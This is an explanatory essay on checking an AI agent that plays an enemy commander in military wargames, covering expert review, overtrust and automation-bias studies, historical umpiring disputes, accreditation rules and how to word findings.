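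To test the experts, the checker should also include several orders that Red's commanders actually gave at little-known river crossings, each with its own situation report. Many specialists might call the Russian plan for the Siverskyi Donets crossing implausible if nobody had told them it was real. If the six experts reject a third of Red's real orders, their rejection of one of the agent's orders is weak evidence that the order is implausible.

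Removing the labels won't always hide which orders are the AI's. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), most of the five admissions officers who judged a set of 100 essays could partly tell which ones an AI had written. But experts failed to recognise AI work in two studies covered by *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of research on the subject. In one, eight spine surgery faculty members and fellows could not tell AI-written application statements from human ones. In the other, 45 psychologists and psychotherapists could not tell an AI's mental health advice from an expert's.

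Those officers rated each essay's quality and how likely it was to be AI-written, and the experts on Red can rate orders the same way. If they give lower ratings to orders they suspect are the AI's, the suspicion may be lowering the ratings, or the experts may suspect those orders because they don't look like Red's. Comparing the ratings of human-written orders that the experts wrongly suspected with those of human-written orders they didn't suspect gives some indication of which is happening, though it can't fully separate the two explanations.

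Each expert should get the orders in a different random sequence, since many of the infantry officers stuck to an early verdict. Repeating a few orders later in the set shows whether each expert judges the same order consistently.

### Predicting before seeing the order

The experts should read the situation and state how likely Red is to choose each option before they see any order, so that a well-written order can't influence their estimates. The planning staff needs these estimates because knowing that Red could choose an option doesn't establish how often Red would choose it.

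The predictions still need checking. In *The Ombudsman*, Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong compared 106 forecasts by experts with 169 by novices about eight real conflicts. Experts correctly predicted the parties' decisions 32% of the time and novices 29%, compared with 28% for guessing, according to INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*. More experienced experts did no better. In Green and Armstrong (2017), novices imagined 100 similar situations and estimated how often each decision would occur, but this did not make their forecasts more accurate.

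Specialists on Red may do better than that, because they know that they are predicting Red. At least one of the conflicts, a border dispute between Iraq and Syria, was disguised, so an expert on either country could not easily use that knowledge. The checker can test the specialists by having them predict Red's choices at the twelve past crossings and scoring their predictions with the same log score used for the agent. The checker should leave out any crossing whose outcome an expert remembers, just as with a language model.

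### Describing the scale and reporting agreement

Experts differ in what they mean by "plausible" or "7 out of 10". Goerger and colleagues recommend describing every point on the scale for each question. Describing only the two ends is easier but leaves experts to disagree about the middle, where most of the difficult decisions are. They also recommend training experts beforehand with examples of poor, fair and excellent performance. *WARBENCH* (2026) shows how to make broad standards more specific. Three experts in military law broke general legal principles down into checklists, some yes-or-no and some graded, for judging military decisions.

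For the river, the scale could have four levels:

- **Impossible:** Red's commander lacks the means or authority to give this order.
- **Rare:** Red's commanders would give it in fewer than one in ten such situations.
- **Common:** they would give it in between one in ten and half of such situations.
- **Usual:** they would give it in more than half.

Experts also need a "can't tell" option for cases where, for instance, an order depends on bridging equipment that the situation report does not mention. The checker should count those answers separately and find out what information was missing.

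The experts should give their ratings before they discuss them. Campbell and Bolton warn against what modellers call BOGSAT, "bunch of guys sitting around a table", in which one confident speaker can decide the group's judgement. They also advise against relying only on experts who helped build the model. A specialist who wrote Red's profile will probably recognise their own ideas in the agent's orders and find them convincing.

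The published result should show how much the experts agreed. Imanov and colleagues had 47 experts rate the plausibility of 100 wargame scenarios that SANDKASTEN-I generated. The average rating was 8.10 out of 10, just above the target of 8.0. This average doesn't show whether the experts agreed about any one scenario. A plausible scenario can also contain decisions that the adversary would not make.

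Even a high rate of agreement can mislead when experts approve almost everything. Suppose two experts each call 85% of orders plausible, choosing them at random. They will agree on about 75% of the orders by luck alone:

0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745

If real experts with the same approval rate agree on 80% of orders, they agree only a little more often than they would by chance, and Krippendorff's alpha would be about 0.22.

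### The river order under the better review

Suppose the six specialists now review the river decision in this way. Before seeing an order, they give these probabilities for what Red would do:

| Expert | Press on | Pause | Shift | Ask for reinforcements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 5% | 15% | 0% |
| B | 55% | 25% | 15% | 5% |
| C | 55% | 25% | 15% | 5% |
| D | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| E | 45% | 35% | 15% | 5% |
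| F | 40% | 40% | 15% | 5% |
| **Average** | **54%** | **27%** | **15%** | **4%** |

The five experts who called the pause plausible, B to F, made predictions consistent with that judgment. But none of them expects Red to pause more than 40% of the time, and the agent pauses in 70% of its runs. Their predictions therefore imply that the agent pauses too often, although nobody asked them that directly.

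The experts then read the order and rate it. Expert A calls it rare; B, C and D call it common; and E and F call it usual. Before reading it, E and F had put the chance of a pause at 35% and 40%, so reading a sensible order seems to have raised their estimates. The checker should report both sets of answers but rely mainly on the earlier set when judging how often Red would pause.

Six experts are a small sample. If five of six call an order plausible, the 95% interval for the share of all such experts who would agree runs from about 44% to 97%. The experts' predictions also aren't fully independent of the reference record, because specialists on Red have probably studied many of the same twelve crossings. Their average of 27% for the pause is close to the record's 25%, but this agreement adds less support than it appears to.

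Expert A's reason for dissenting may be more useful than any of the ratings. A expects Red to press on because, in A's experience, army headquarters takes at least six hours to release its heavy guns. In its order, the agent requests those guns but allows only two hours for the bombardment. The checker can compare A's claim with the records of Red's exercises. If A is right, the guns would arrive too late, and the agent needs this information before it decides whether waiting is worthwhile.

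## Why plausible simulations are trusted too much

One sensible order can raise a specialist's estimate of a pause. A planning staff that knows less about Red and reads a whole campaign of such orders can easily go further and treat the agent as a source of facts about the enemy. This is overtrust, which means relying on a simulation more than the evidence for its accuracy warrants. Overtrust has several causes, and each has a sign that an organiser can watch for.

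### Explanations that make a choice seem inevitable

The agent justifies its order to pause by saying that the brigade has lost 30% of its vehicles, the guns can suppress the defenders, and enough daylight remains to cross afterwards. But the same agent pressed on in 3 of its 20 runs, and it can justify that order just as fluently by saying that the defenders are still digging in and that a brigade waiting on an open bank will lose more vehicles. Someone who reads only one of these explanations will find it hard to imagine the commander doing anything else.

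Extra detail makes an account more convincing but less likely to be true. Suppose the agent's account of the next two hours requires army headquarters to release the guns in time, the shells to hit the defenders, the defenders to stay where they are, and the boats to arrive before dark. If each step independently has an 80% chance of happening, the chance that all four happen is 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

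*The jobs AI can't do in a wargame* (Turn Zero, 2026), a practitioner's article, warns that AI output sounds right whether or not it is, and recommends that someone who knows the subject look for answers that are too convenient. This is opinion based on running games, but an organiser can turn it into a test by asking the staff to write down why Red paused and what would have made Red press on. People who can answer only the first question have probably accepted the agent's explanation without judging it.

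### Deference to automated advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability justifies. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) looked for it in a military task. They recruited 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by features such as the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten more aircraft. They had 7 or 10 seconds for each, and part of the aircraft was hidden.

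In most rounds an adviser then gave its own identification, and participants could change theirs. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its advice was right.

Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. When the adviser was an AI, the rate was 20% among people who knew the least about AI, peaked at 25% among those who knew somewhat more, and fell to 16% among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. But changing an answer isn't always a mistake. The average participant got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The rates therefore include justified reliance on the adviser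 as well as excessive reliance.

A follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), measured mistakes directly. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, did the same task as participants in the earlier survey. The study compared them with 702 people from that survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group in 9.0%. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. For trials with wrong advice only, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores and knowledge of AI.

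That is fairly encouraging for armies, although it doesn't show that military training made the difference, and Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove the cause. The cadets took the survey three years after the public did, and fewer than half of those invited completed it.

They also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that people discount good advice more often than they accept bad advice. The 45% figure is hard to accept as it stands. The number of trials matches the total number of easier rounds with an AI adviser, and the AI was right in only about half of those, so participants would have had to reject about nine in ten correct answers. That makes sense only if the count includes people who already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change.

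The most worrying result for anyone using an AI-played commander is that the cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made no significant difference. The supposedly well-tested adviser was right no more often than the other, because Kahn and colleagues had randomised the accuracy of the advice, yet they treat the cadets' response as a sign of good judgement. Labelling an agent "validated" could have the same effect on a planning staff, even if it had been validated only as a training opponent.

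The error rates might well be higher in a wargame. A cadet could compare the aircraft with a guide, but no guide shows an officer whether Red would pause. The river decision is more like the harder rounds, which Kahn and colleagues left out of this analysis because one feature was completely hidden and nobody could check the advice. They also cite an earlier review, which found that people make more of these errors when an aid is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Officers may therefore scrutinize an agent less on the fifth turn if it has handled ammunition and bridging correctly for four.

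To detect deference, the organiser can have officers write down their predictions before and after each of the agent's orders. Red's record should support some of the orders and contradict others. Officers whose predictions shift equally far towards both kinds of order are deferring to the agent.

### Results that suit the sponsor

People check results that surprise them and accept those they expected. This is often sensible, but it distorts a wargame even when every correction is right. Suppose an agent playing Red makes twenty doubtful decisions. Ten favour Blue's plan, ten count against it, and five in each group are errors. The staff rechecks only the ten unwelcome decisions, finds the five errors and reverses them. The report now has fifteen decisions in favour of the plan and five against, although the true figures are ten and ten.

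To detect one-sided scrutiny, an organiser can log every request to recheck, rerun or overrule a decision and note which side it would help. If people were equally ready to question results that favoured either side, the chance of eight challenges in a row all helping Blue would be 1 in 256.

Two famous games between human players show organisers rejecting Red's successes, though the popular versions of both stories leave out a good deal.

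#### The Japanese games before Midway

In early May 1942, the Japanese navy gamed its plan to capture Midway, an American-held atoll in the Pacific. The chief umpire was Rear Admiral Ugaki Matome, chief of staff to the fleet's commander, Admiral Yamamoto. In the usual account, American bombers attacked the Japanese carriers and the dice gave nine hits, enough to sink the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*. Ugaki cut the hits to three, which saved the *Akagi*, and the *Kaga* reappeared in a later game. American aircraft destroyed both ships in the real battle a month later. In a simpler version, from a U.S. Naval Institute (2002) commentary, umpires cancelled the sinkings to avoid offending their superiors.

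The Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (2021) gives two reasons for caution. No records of the game survive, and the story comes from a book by Fuchida Mitsuo, a naval aviator whose other accounts of the war contain known errors. Ugaki's ruling was also defensible, because the bombers in the game flew from Midway and attacked from high altitude, and such bombers hit no ships in the real battle. Dive bombers from American carriers did the damage.

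The museum's article calls Fuchida the only witness. But Hanson (2016) notes in *Improving Operational Wargaming*, a US Army staff college monograph, that Fuchida's co-author, Okumiya, was the umpire whose ruling Ugaki reversed. So Okumiya was well placed to know what happened, though he was hardly impartial.

Hanson describes another ruling that was harder to justify. Red's carriers arrived earlier than the Japanese plan assumed, attacked from the flank and badly damaged the Japanese carriers. An umpire declared the move "impossible", repositioned Red's ships and replayed the turn, despite the Red player's tearful pleas. In the actual battle, the American fleet attacked at roughly the same time and place.

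The American fleet was there because codebreakers had read Japanese messages, which the Red player could hardly have known. So the game had shown that such an attack was possible, which was enough reason to plan for one, but it had not predicted the American decision or the reasons for it. Yamamoto asked what the carriers would do if the Americans ambushed them while their aircraft were away attacking Midway. An air officer answered with a motto meaning roughly "We'll wipe them out." Yamamoto then told the carrier force to hold back half of its level bombers, armed with torpedoes, but the force did not follow that instruction in the battle.

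Eight months earlier, the same navy had responded to a bad result by changing its plan. In a September 1941 game of the attack on Pearl Harbor, Red's patrols found the approaching fleet, and Red disrupted both attack waves and sank two Japanese carriers. The planners rerouted the carriers to approach from the north and make a fast run south overnight, and the revised plan did much better. Hanson attributes the change in attitude by the time of the Midway game mainly to overconfidence after a string of victories.

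#### Millennium Challenge 2002

In July and August 2002, the US military tested a new way of fighting, called rapid decisive operations, in an exercise that cost $250 million. According to U.S. Joint Forces Command, which ran it, more than 13,500 people took part at 25 locations. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded Red. He struck first with missiles and sank much of Blue's fleet. The controllers restored most of the ships and continued the exercise.

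Van Riper's account, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), was secret until the Pentagon released part of it in 2024 (National Security Archive, 2024). According to the account, a retired naval officer assessed the damage and judged that Blue had lost major warships and amphibious ships. The controllers accepted the loss of only four ships, none of them major warships or amphibious ships. A later examination found that a fault in the simulation had kept Blue from shooting down missiles launched by aircraft, but removing every hit by those missiles saved only one ship, a cruiser. Van Riper writes that the controllers had worked backwards from the ships Blue needed to continue.

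Restoring the fleet may have been justified, because thousands of people had gathered to practise what came next. Hanson argues that umpires may change an outcome to serve another legitimate purpose, provided they record what happened and why. The later interventions harmed the experiment more. From 29 July the exercise director sent instructions to Red's chief of staff, bypassing Van Riper. On 5 August, when Blue could not assemble enough force to take four defended islands, the controllers told Red to script the surrender of two of them.

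One dispute was about Red's adversary profile. Van Riper intended to use nerve gas if Blue invaded the mainland. The exercise director refused because this did not match the Red commander's "persona". Van Riper maintains that the persona clearly included using chemical weapons in exactly that case. Three days later the controllers refused another request, this time because Blue's response would have involved information too secret for the exercise. An organiser should be suspicious when controllers keep rejecting an order but change their reason for doing so.

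Van Riper was involved in the dispute and describes his own evaluations as subjective. Hanson reports that the organisers accused him of exceeding his role and that senior officials denied any undue influence, but that Blue's commander defended Van Riper's methods. The strongest evidence in Van Riper's account is the controllers' messages, in which they discuss switching off one of Red's air defence sites because it was close to the route of an airborne landing.

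Winning doesn't prove that Van Riper played Red correctly, since nobody knows what a real commander with those forces would have done. Both games show only that organisers can discard a correct Red as well as accept a wrong one. They can reduce the damage by recording every rejected order and the reason for rejecting it. Turn Zero observes that a Red move someone dismisses with "that would never happen" is often among the most useful results of the day, but only if somebody writes it down.

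### A thousand runs of one agent

If the agent pauses in 700 of 1,000 runs, the staff can estimate its rate of pausing at 70%, give or take about 3 points. Red paused in three of twelve past cases, which gives a rate of 25% with a 95% interval from about 9% to 53%. The agent's rate looks much better established, but its 3-point margin doesn't measure how far the agent's behavior may differ from Red's.

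Suppose Red's true rate is 25%. The agent is then wrong by 45 points however often it runs. Chance adds a typical error of about 10 points with 20 runs and 1.4 points with 1,000. The two kinds of error combine as squares, so the typical total is:

- with 20 runs, √(45² + 10²) ≈ 46 points
- with 1,000 runs, √(45² + 1.4²) ≈ 45 points

The other 980 runs improve the estimate of Red by about one point.

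All 1,000 runs use the same model, profile and situation report. If none of these mentions that army headquarters needs six hours to release its heavy guns, the agent will overlook the delay in every run. Changing the inputs gives a better idea of the uncertainty. In the earlier test, the agent pressed on in 15% of runs, but in 65% when "whatever the losses" was added to the order, a shift far larger than 3 points.

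A large set of runs also makes it easier to pick examples selectively. If Red presses on in 150 runs and pauses in 700, a briefer can find a vivid example for almost any argument. A chart is suspect if it gives the number of runs but not the number of real cases behind the comparison. A label such as "1,000 runs, 12 crossings" would show how few real cases there are behind a precise-looking result.

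### Agreement between different models

Running several models seems to solve this problem, because their mistakes might differ. Whether it does depends on how independent those mistakes are.

Suppose Red seems equally likely to pause or press on, and each of three models picks Red's real choice 70% of the time. All three pick the pause. If their errors are independent, the pause is 0.7³ ÷ 0.3³, or about 12.7, times as likely as pressing on. If the models are always right or wrong together, it is 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.3, times as likely, the same as with one model.

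Real models are probably somewhere in between, since those in *ANIMASK* and those that Solopova and colleagues tested shared some tendencies. This may be because their makers train them in similar ways on much of the same public text, though an identical prompt could also push different models the same way. In *War Games and the Limits of AI for Airmen* (Schneider and McSpadden, 2026), the wargame researcher Jacquelyn Schneider discusses why AI models tend to escalate when the stakes are open-ended. Three models that shared this tendency would agree on an attack as readily as three cautious models would agree on restraint.

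The checker can look for shared errors by running two models on the twelve past crossings. There are five options, so two models choosing at random among the four wrong ones would pick the same one a quarter of the time. If they give the same answer in three-quarters of the cases they both get wrong, the second model adds little. The clearest warning is several models giving the same answer when the record shows a different one. But twelve crossings won't produce many joint errors, and some wrong answers would tempt anyone, so it helps to check whether human officers make the same mistakes.

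### What a wrong Red does to a plan

Overtrust is dangerous because the staff will choose the plan that works best against the enemy it has been shown. Suppose Blue can man its river positions immediately or lay more mines first. The table gives how many vehicles Blue would lose in each case. The last two columns average those losses, weighted first by how often the agent makes each choice and then by how often Red's commanders made it.

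| Blue's plan | Red pauses | Red presses on | Red shifts | Average at the agent's rates | Average at Red's past rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay mines first | 5 | 40 | 15 | 11.8 | 27.1 |
| Man the positions now | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15.0 | 15.0 |

Laying mines first reduces losses by about three vehicles against the agent, but increases them by about twelve against an enemy that behaves as Red has in the past. Playing more games against the same agent would only make the staff more confident in the worse plan.

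People can make the same mistake without any AI. In Millennium Challenge, according to Van Riper, the controllers' intelligence team assumed that Red would turn to mobile and satellite phones once Blue had destroyed its main communications. Blue could have intercepted those calls, but Red had prepared to send its most sensitive messages by courier and to signal aircraft with lights. The team dropped its assumption only after detailed briefings. If an AI playing Red had switched to phones, Blue's plan to intercept the calls would have looked excellent.

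Rare choices cause a different problem, because they may never appear in the runs. Suppose Red would send a force across an undefended ford behind Blue 5% of the time, but the agent does so in only 0.1% of its runs. In fifty runs, this agent has a 5% chance of making the move at least once, compared with 92% for an agent with the correct rate. Even in 1,000 runs the move would appear about once, and whoever summarised them would probably dismiss it as a glitch. In the Arctic game, specialists noticed that the AI-played Russia never made a direct nuclear threat. Without them, a staff might have concluded that the threat was unlikely.

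### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

There is little published evidence on how to prevent overtrust, and the best of it comes from studies of people identifying aircraft rather than staffs judging an enemy's decisions.

Recording a prediction beforehand is the safeguard closest to what those experiments did, because every participant answered before seeing any advice. It didn't remove the problem, since the public still switched to the wrong answer in about 18% of the trials with wrong advice and the cadets in about 8%. We can't tell how much it helped, because no group saw the advice first. It is still worth doing, because without the earlier prediction nobody can see that an officer has changed their judgment.

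Asking the agent for fuller explanations may backfire. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review of automation bias which found that the most effective designs make users think critically and verify the output independently. Explanations that are hard to follow or too simple can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. At the river, verifying independently means looking up how long army headquarters takes to release its guns, not reading more from the agent about them.

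Showing a staff rival outcomes is sensible, but it still needs testing on AI-played commanders. An organiser could randomly divide forty officers into two groups. Both would read a run in which the agent pauses, and one group would also read a run in which it presses on. All the officers would then estimate how likely Red is to pause. If those who saw only the pause averaged 65% and the others 40%, the second run would have brought them closer to the 25% in the record. The test should also include decisions on which the agent matches the record, because a safeguard that made officers doubt everything would look just as successful on this decision.

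A checker can test the reviewers by planting decisions known to be bad. The aircraft experiments planted wrong advice to measure how often people followed it, and did not test whether planting makes people more careful. Suppose a checker adds 20 bad orders to a review, including some that need ammunition Red doesn't have and some that an agent wrote using another adversary's profile. The reviewers catch 8 of the 20, or 40%, and also find 6 bad orders that nobody planted. If they catch both kinds equally often, there were about 6 ÷ 0.4 = 15 unplanted bad orders, and they missed nine. This estimate is rough because the 95% interval for their catch rate is about 22% to 61%, which would put the total between 10 and 27. It will also be too low if the planted errors are easier to spot than the agent's own. Reviewers who know about the planted orders may read more carefully than usual, so their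 catch rate may not apply to reviews without planted orders.

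## Deciding what the agent may be used for

In the checks, the AI-played Red commander gave mostly workable orders but paused at the river far more often than Red's real commanders do. Whether a staff should use the agent depends on the job, so someone has to write down which jobs it may do, who approved them and what would cancel the approval.

### Who approves a simulation in the US military

Under the DoD instruction on verification, validation and accreditation, issued in September 2024, the service or command that has a model built or modified must ensure that it is verified and validated, and the one that uses the model must accredit it. Each service has the final say on whether a model represents its own forces accurately, and the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) has the final say on foreign forces.

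An American staff could therefore accredit the river agent for its own exercises, but it couldn't overrule the DIA on whether the agent resembles Red. This separation helps because the staff wants the agent to pass. The rule covers "non-U.S. forces and capabilities", which clearly includes a corps but may not include the temperament of a foreign president. Anyone building an AI-played leader should therefore find out early who has the final say on whether it resembles the real one.

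Accreditation is always for a specific intended use, and the statement of that use has to cover the class of problem, how the user will apply the model, and the kind of output it will produce. For example, "to suggest ways Red might cross a defended river, in written orders that planners read one at a time" covers all three, whereas "support to planning" doesn't properly cover any of them.

Approving an agent for one use doesn't approve it for others. In *Navy Introduces Joint Warfighter Evaluation Pilot for Future Flag Officers* (2026), the U.S. Naval War College announced wargames that will help the Navy judge whether senior officers are fit for promotion to admiral. If an AI agent ever played the opponent in these games, it would have to be equally difficult for every candidate. An agent that attacks at once in some games and waits in others would test candidates differently, though that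 variety is welcome in ordinary training.

The paperwork follows a Department of Defense standard, *Documentation of Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (MIL-STD-3022, 2008). It has templates for a verification and validation plan and report, and for an accreditation plan and report. Writing the plans first makes it harder to choose the pass criteria after seeing the results. The validation report must list the model's assumptions, limitations, risks and unresolved issues. The April 2012 version is still active, so the templates are much older than today's language models.

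### When the supplier changes the model

The DoD instruction does not mention artificial intelligence, but it defines a model broadly enough to include an AI-played commander. A separate manual, *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024), has rules for simulations used in operational and live-fire tests rather than in planning wargames.

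The rules fit a language model least well when its supplier can change it. The DoD requires the record to identify the version of the model under review, which works for software that the military installs and updates itself. But a supplier that runs the model on its own computers may alter or retire it on its own schedule. The DoD's instruction calls for verification and validation throughout a model's life but doesn't list which changes cancel an approval. *Management of Army Modeling and Simulation* (2025) updated the U.S. Army's validation policy and clarified its rules on controlling and recording changes to a system (configuration management).

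It is safest for the user to hold a copy of the model that nobody else can change. Otherwise, the contract should guarantee a fixed version, and the checker should rerun a few standard decisions before every game. Suppose the checker has run the river decision 200 times and the agent paused in 140. In 50 new runs, an unchanged agent should pause about 35 times. The count would fall below 28 or above 42 in only about one such test in 25, so a result outside that range is a reason to investigate.

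Testing only one decision could miss a change that affects only other situations. But if nothing had changed, testing ten decisions this way would still produce at least one alarm about a third of the time. An alarm should therefore lead to a longer rerun of the decision that triggered it before anyone withdraws the agent.

The instruction also recommends considering a model's history of use when deciding whether to reuse it. But a planning staff cannot treat a long record of successful training games as evidence of how often Red attacks.

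### What the decision log should contain

The log lets someone who wasn't present reconstruct each decision.

| Entry | What the checker records for the river |
|---|---|
| Model | Supplier, exact version, settings and date |
| Full prompt | The profile, situation report, memory of earlier turns and order to cross, word for word |
| Options considered | The five options on the menu, and any alternatives the agent discussed |
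| Choice | The order in its original wording, and the results of all 20 runs: 14 pauses, 3 assaults and 3 shifts |
| Reasons | The agent's explanation that the brigade has lost 30% of its vehicles, with a note that this may not be the cause |
| Reviewer's verdict | "Red could give this order, but the agent gives it too often", with the reviewer's name and any missing facts |

If the agent ran more than once, the log must also show which run the controllers used in the game and how they chose it. The agent attacks immediately in 15% of runs, so a controller who wants an attack and allows up to five tries will get one in 56% of games (1 − 0.85⁵). If the log contains only the chosen run, nobody will know that the controller chose the attack.

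Records of this kind are now rare for games between people. In an interview with the Hoover Institution, Jacquelyn Schneider explains that some reports from the 1960s include verbatim notes, which show why players acted as they did. Modern reports are usually polished summaries written for a sponsor. Schneider blames the loss of stenographers, and adds that some candid remarks later embarrassed the players. Software can easily save the full text of an AI-played game, but someone still has to make sure it is kept alongside the sponsor's summary.

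### Events that call for new checks

When the agent runs on a new model, the checker has to repeat every test that involves running the agent. The checker can reuse the doctrinal statements, the coded crossings, the officers' choices and the specialists' predictions, because none of them came from the old model. The checker should also test the new model's recall of the crossings.

After the profile changes, the checker should repeat the profile removal test and the backtest. The checker should also search the new text for the twelve crossings, in case an editor has added any of them as examples.

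The effect of a new leader depends on whom the agent represents. The river agent represents Red's corps commanders in general, so a new corps commander changes nothing. A new army commander who gives each corps control of its own heavy artillery would matter a great deal, because the agent would no longer have to request that artillery. If the agent plays a named leader who has left office, everything in the profile about that person's temperament has to be removed.

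The agent may have no relevant evidence for a new theatre. The twelve crossings are of defended rivers, so they don't show how Red's commanders would attack a mountain pass or land on a coast. Red's general doctrine may still apply, but the checker has to confirm the supplies, distances and chain of command again.

An agent needs new checks when the scenario's objective changes, even if the model and profile stay the same. A new objective can make a cautious agent aggressive, as it did in League and Dawson's game and at the river.

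### The verdict on the river agent

The verdict should fit on one page, because the people who use the agent won't read the full validation report. The verdict for the river might read as follows.

> This verdict covers the AI-played Red corps commander, using the model version and profile in the attached log, when deciding how to cross a defended river before dark. The agent represents Red's corps commanders in general, not the officer now in command. Instructors may use it as a training opponent, because Red could carry out the agent's orders either to pause or to attack at once, and real commanders have chosen both. The agent attacks at once too rarely, so instructors should decide how often students face that attack. Planners may use the agent to suggest options, but they must confirm that Red could carry out an option before adding it to a plan, and must not give it a probability based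 on the agent's runs. The absence of an action from the agent's suggestions is not evidence that Red would avoid it. Nobody may use the agent to estimate how often Red would pause or attack. It paused in 14 of 20 runs, while Red's commanders paused in 3 of 12 wartime crossings, and six specialists put the chance of a pause at 27% on average. The agent paused about as often without its profile. We still need to learn whether army headquarters takes six hours to release its heavy guns, and whether Red's bridging equipment survived. This approval ends if the model, profile, objective, theatre or intended use changes, or if Red changes who controls its artillery.

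The missing facts matter less for training than for planning, because an instructor can decide that the bridging equipment survived and write that into the scenario. The instructor can also add "whatever the losses" to Red's order to produce more assaults, as long as the verdict lists that wording as an approved variant. Students and instructors need preparation too. Small Wars Journal reports that students had two hours of training on writing prompts and on how a human overrides the system before the Army staff college exercise with an AI adjudicator.

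Davis and Bracken (2022) recommend a use close to having the agent suggest options. In *Artificial Intelligence for Wargaming and Modeling*, they argue that AI should help players understand how an adversary might see a situation, including an adversary who is uncertain or misinformed.

Matlin (2026) takes a stricter view in *Position*, arguing that no wargame using language models should inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case, which is a documented argument, with evidence, that the system is safe for that use. For now, Matlin would use open-ended wargames only to test AI agents that might influence real decisions. Having engineers confirm an option partly addresses this concern, because the planners no longer rely on the agent to judge whether the option is feasible. But the agent still influences which options the planners spend their time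 on, and one of the failures Matlin lists is a "failure of strategic imagination". The planners should therefore write their own list of options before they read the agent's.

### How to word the findings

A careful verdict does little good if the final report turns the agent's choices into facts about Red.

| Use | Wording the evidence supports | Wording to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Training | "Students faced an AI opponent that attacked at once in half the games, a rate the instructors chose." | "Students practised against Red's most likely behaviour." |
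| Suggesting options | "The agent once sent engineers to an unguarded railway bridge. Our engineers confirmed that Red's vehicles could cross it. We have no estimate of how likely Red is to try." | "There is a 2% chance that Red will use the railway bridge." |
| Estimating likelihood | "Red's commanders attacked at once in 7 of 12 wartime crossings. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 81%. We did not use the agent for this estimate." | "Red paused in 70% of 1,000 simulations." |

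Reports should say "the agent paused" rather than "Red paused", because most readers will take "Red" to mean the enemy, not the player in the game. Reports should also avoid "Red would" and "Red is likely to" when the only evidence is the agent's behaviour.

### Should AI agents replace human Red players?

People still disagree about replacing human players with AI agents. The U.S. Naval War College held what it called the first conference on AI in analytical wargaming on 29 and 30 September 2026.

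Supporters' first argument for using AI agents is that they can play many more games than people can. Turn Zero's *Adapt the Doctrine, Not Just the Kit* (2026) points out that human games are so expensive that organisers usually get one or two runs with one group of players. AI agents can play a scenario thousands of times under different conditions, and people can then play the few branches that matter. The article describes AI as able to play a "decent (not perfect)" Red. One objection is that thousands of runs can repeat the same mistake, as the river agent's caution shows. A June 2025 War on the Rocks article by Naval War College authors objects more broadly that more technology doesn't necessarily make a wargame more rigorous.

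The next argument for using an agent is that it could save money. Large human games can require many resources, as the Naval War College's Global 21 did, but the AI and simulation tools in that game didn't make it cheaper. Compton and colleagues report that the tools required more computing equipment, specialists, staff and space. Because the tools were used for analysis and adjudication, this doesn't show what an AI-played Red would cost. A single agent on an existing network could be very cheap to run, but it would not be cheap to check properly.

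The supporters' best argument may be that human Red players have problems too. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* notes that Chinese or Russian players are hard to get, so Americans usually have to play those roles. The intended Americans may not turn up either. An article by the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) describes a hypothetical Pentagon game in which the organisers invited four-star generals and got substitutes. The checker tested the agent on twelve past crossings, but few organisers would do the same with a human Red cell before trusting its moves.

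Schneider's games offer some evidence that national habits affect play. In the Hoover interview, Schneider says that Americans of all kinds tend to hedge on their first move, gathering intelligence and playing for time, while some foreign audiences are more aggressive. Military officers in South America were also more willing than NATO players to attack an enemy's nuclear forces early. These are a designer's impressions from many games, not a controlled comparison. If they are right, an American Red cell might wait at the river out of national habit.

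Sceptics can answer that a language model has the same problem, because its training text is also full of American assumptions. They can add that a human Red player can explain a decision afterwards and admit to guessing. People's explanations aren't always accurate either, but a specialist who has studied Red for twenty years can at least point to evidence that others can check.

The sceptics' main argument is that language models don't play as people do. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that models will ever handle matrix games as professionals do. In these games, players say what they want to do and argue why it should work. Cohen argues that people bring grudges, preferences and poor memories to a game and treat it as a test of survival, while a model optimises its output for its goal. Cohen adds that a model draws on far more information than even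 a well-informed expert, which makes it a worse stand-in for a person.

The point about knowledge is hard to answer, because telling models to ignore what they know removes only part of that knowledge's effect. The point about grudges is weaker when the player represents an adversary, because an American officer's dislike of the facilitator makes the game more human without making the officer more like Red's general. Cohen's argument is strongest for the Blue side, when the sponsor wants to learn how its own officials behave.

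Wargaming Weekly's *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming?* argues similarly that analytic games exist to draw information out of the players, so an AI player has no place in them, and AI is more useful for adjudication and analysis. Supporters of AI players can reply that when the information is supposed to come from Blue's officers, Red only has to present them with a realistic problem. This role is close to the training use, and the river agent could fill it.

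Schneider doubts that models behave like people under pressure. The published definition of a wargame that she helped write includes human players, and her games study how people decide with incomplete information. In the podcast with McSpadden, she also raised concerns about the models' tendency to escalate. Supporters can cite the games in which models avoided war, and the river agent, which is too cautious. These examples show that the models' errors vary with the game, not that models behave like people under pressure.

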